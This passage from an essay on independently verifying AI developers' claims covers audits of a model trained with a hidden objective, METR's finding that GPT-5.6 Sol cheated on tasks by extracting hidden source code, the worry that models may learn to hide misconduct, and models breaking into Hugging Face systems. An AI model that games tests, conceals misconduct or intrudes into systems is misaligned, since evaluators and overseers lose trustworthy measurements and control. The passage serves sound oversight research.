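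Another way to check auditors is to give them a model with a planted fault. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. An oversight body could use such exercises to compare auditors and to learn how far to trust a clean report from a team with limited access.

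These checks answer Meyer, Rowan and Power only where a second person can repeat the measurement or someone already knows the right answer. If an auditor reports that a company has a healthy attitude to safety, nobody can check that by taking a second reading, as they could at a chimney. An audit made up mostly of such judgements could still be a ceremony, however many people review it.

### Three results for one model

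A competent and candid evaluator sometimes can't give a single answer. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

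METR had to decide how to count the cheating, and the decision changed the result enormously:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 40 per cent if the five cheating attempts are left out. Only the 70 per cent rate would put tasks of this length within the model's time horizon.

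METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a buyer who wants the work done properly. But a model that cheats may still be able to solve the task honestly, so the low figure could understate its ability. METR published all the estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. Someone who quoted only the first estimate could give the model a very different reputation from someone who quoted only the last, even if both quoted accurately.

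METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors, based partly on the general trend in AI and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The outside evaluation therefore relied to some extent on the developer's own, so the two were not separate confirmations.

METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported similar misconduct in its own use of the model, because a company that could detect these problems might detect worse ones. METR added that it could become more worried if a future model showed much less misconduct, because the model might have learned to hide it. Outsiders who only test such a model before its release can't tell whether it behaves well or hides its misconduct. They would need to see how the company trains and monitors it.

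### Whether companies act on the findings

A developer may also leave a fault in place after an outsider finds it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports dating from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the findings, 211 were adverse ones about a particular model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard. The researchers judged that 179 of these involved a significant risk, and looked for a specific, proportionate public response from the company that mentioned the finding, such as a new safeguard.

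They found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have done more than this suggests, because a developer that quietly fixed a problem, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Many of the findings were also about hazards rather than false claims. But outsiders can't see a quiet fix, so a customer who reads an old report of a dangerous fault has to test the model again or take the developer's word that the fault is gone.

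### Who can redact, delay or refuse

Many outside evaluations could have shown a developer's claim to be false, but they fall short of independent verification because the developer can suppress part of the result. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organisations understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of this review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on information not yet public. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

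Since then, the leading American developers have begun to accept embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's. The first attempts were small. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into systems at the company Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't question the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

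Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a larger arrangement with METR on October 15. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR employees would work at Anthropic and that the company could not veto their conclusions. The company could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

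In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it made clearer how much redaction matters. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the assessment for eleven weeks and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times. METR took no payment but used free computing credits from Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

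Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold details that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers when a conclusion depended on evidence they couldn't see.

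So Anthropic did not suppress the result, and on that point the assessment meets the definition of independent verification. But readers can't check METR's reasoning, and must trust METR much as they had to trust Anthropic. This is an improvement if METR is more impartial than the company. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR itself discloses. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

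METR's record suggests that it does not merely approve what Anthropic does. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence. It also compared a later public report with the private version. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been literally true, and only someone with access to the private figures could have shown how much it left out. But this record doesn't resolve the concern about authority, since Anthropic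 can still end the arrangement.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) will each examine an agreed subject and publish their own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Using four evaluators makes it less likely that all of them share a blind spot. But a company that has to agree to each subject can refuse one without changing a finished report, much as the Turk's exhibitors could decline to open a particular door.

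The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says companies should be allowed to redact only for a limited time and only to protect things such as intellectual property, privacy and security. It also says companies should not tie evaluators' pay to their findings or retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions, and that evaluators need funding that will continue through a dispute. Charnock, Williams and colleagues add that evaluators should say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. METR already does this. The letter's terms would considerably strengthen current arrangements, but no company has to accept them.

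The European Union can compel a company to cooperate. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, require access to the models, including their source code, and evaluate them itself or through independent experts. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer, including for refusing access, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

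These powers come closest to independent verification, because the developer has no say in whether the Commission reaches an adverse conclusion. But the Commission has to decide to use them, and the public may not learn the details of its conclusion because it must protect trade secrets. In the meantime, much of the outside testing in Europe is done under a voluntary code of practice that asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice. A developer could offer three weeks of remote questions and call that appropriate, but this would not have exposed the weaknesses that METR's employee found in Anthropic's monitoring.
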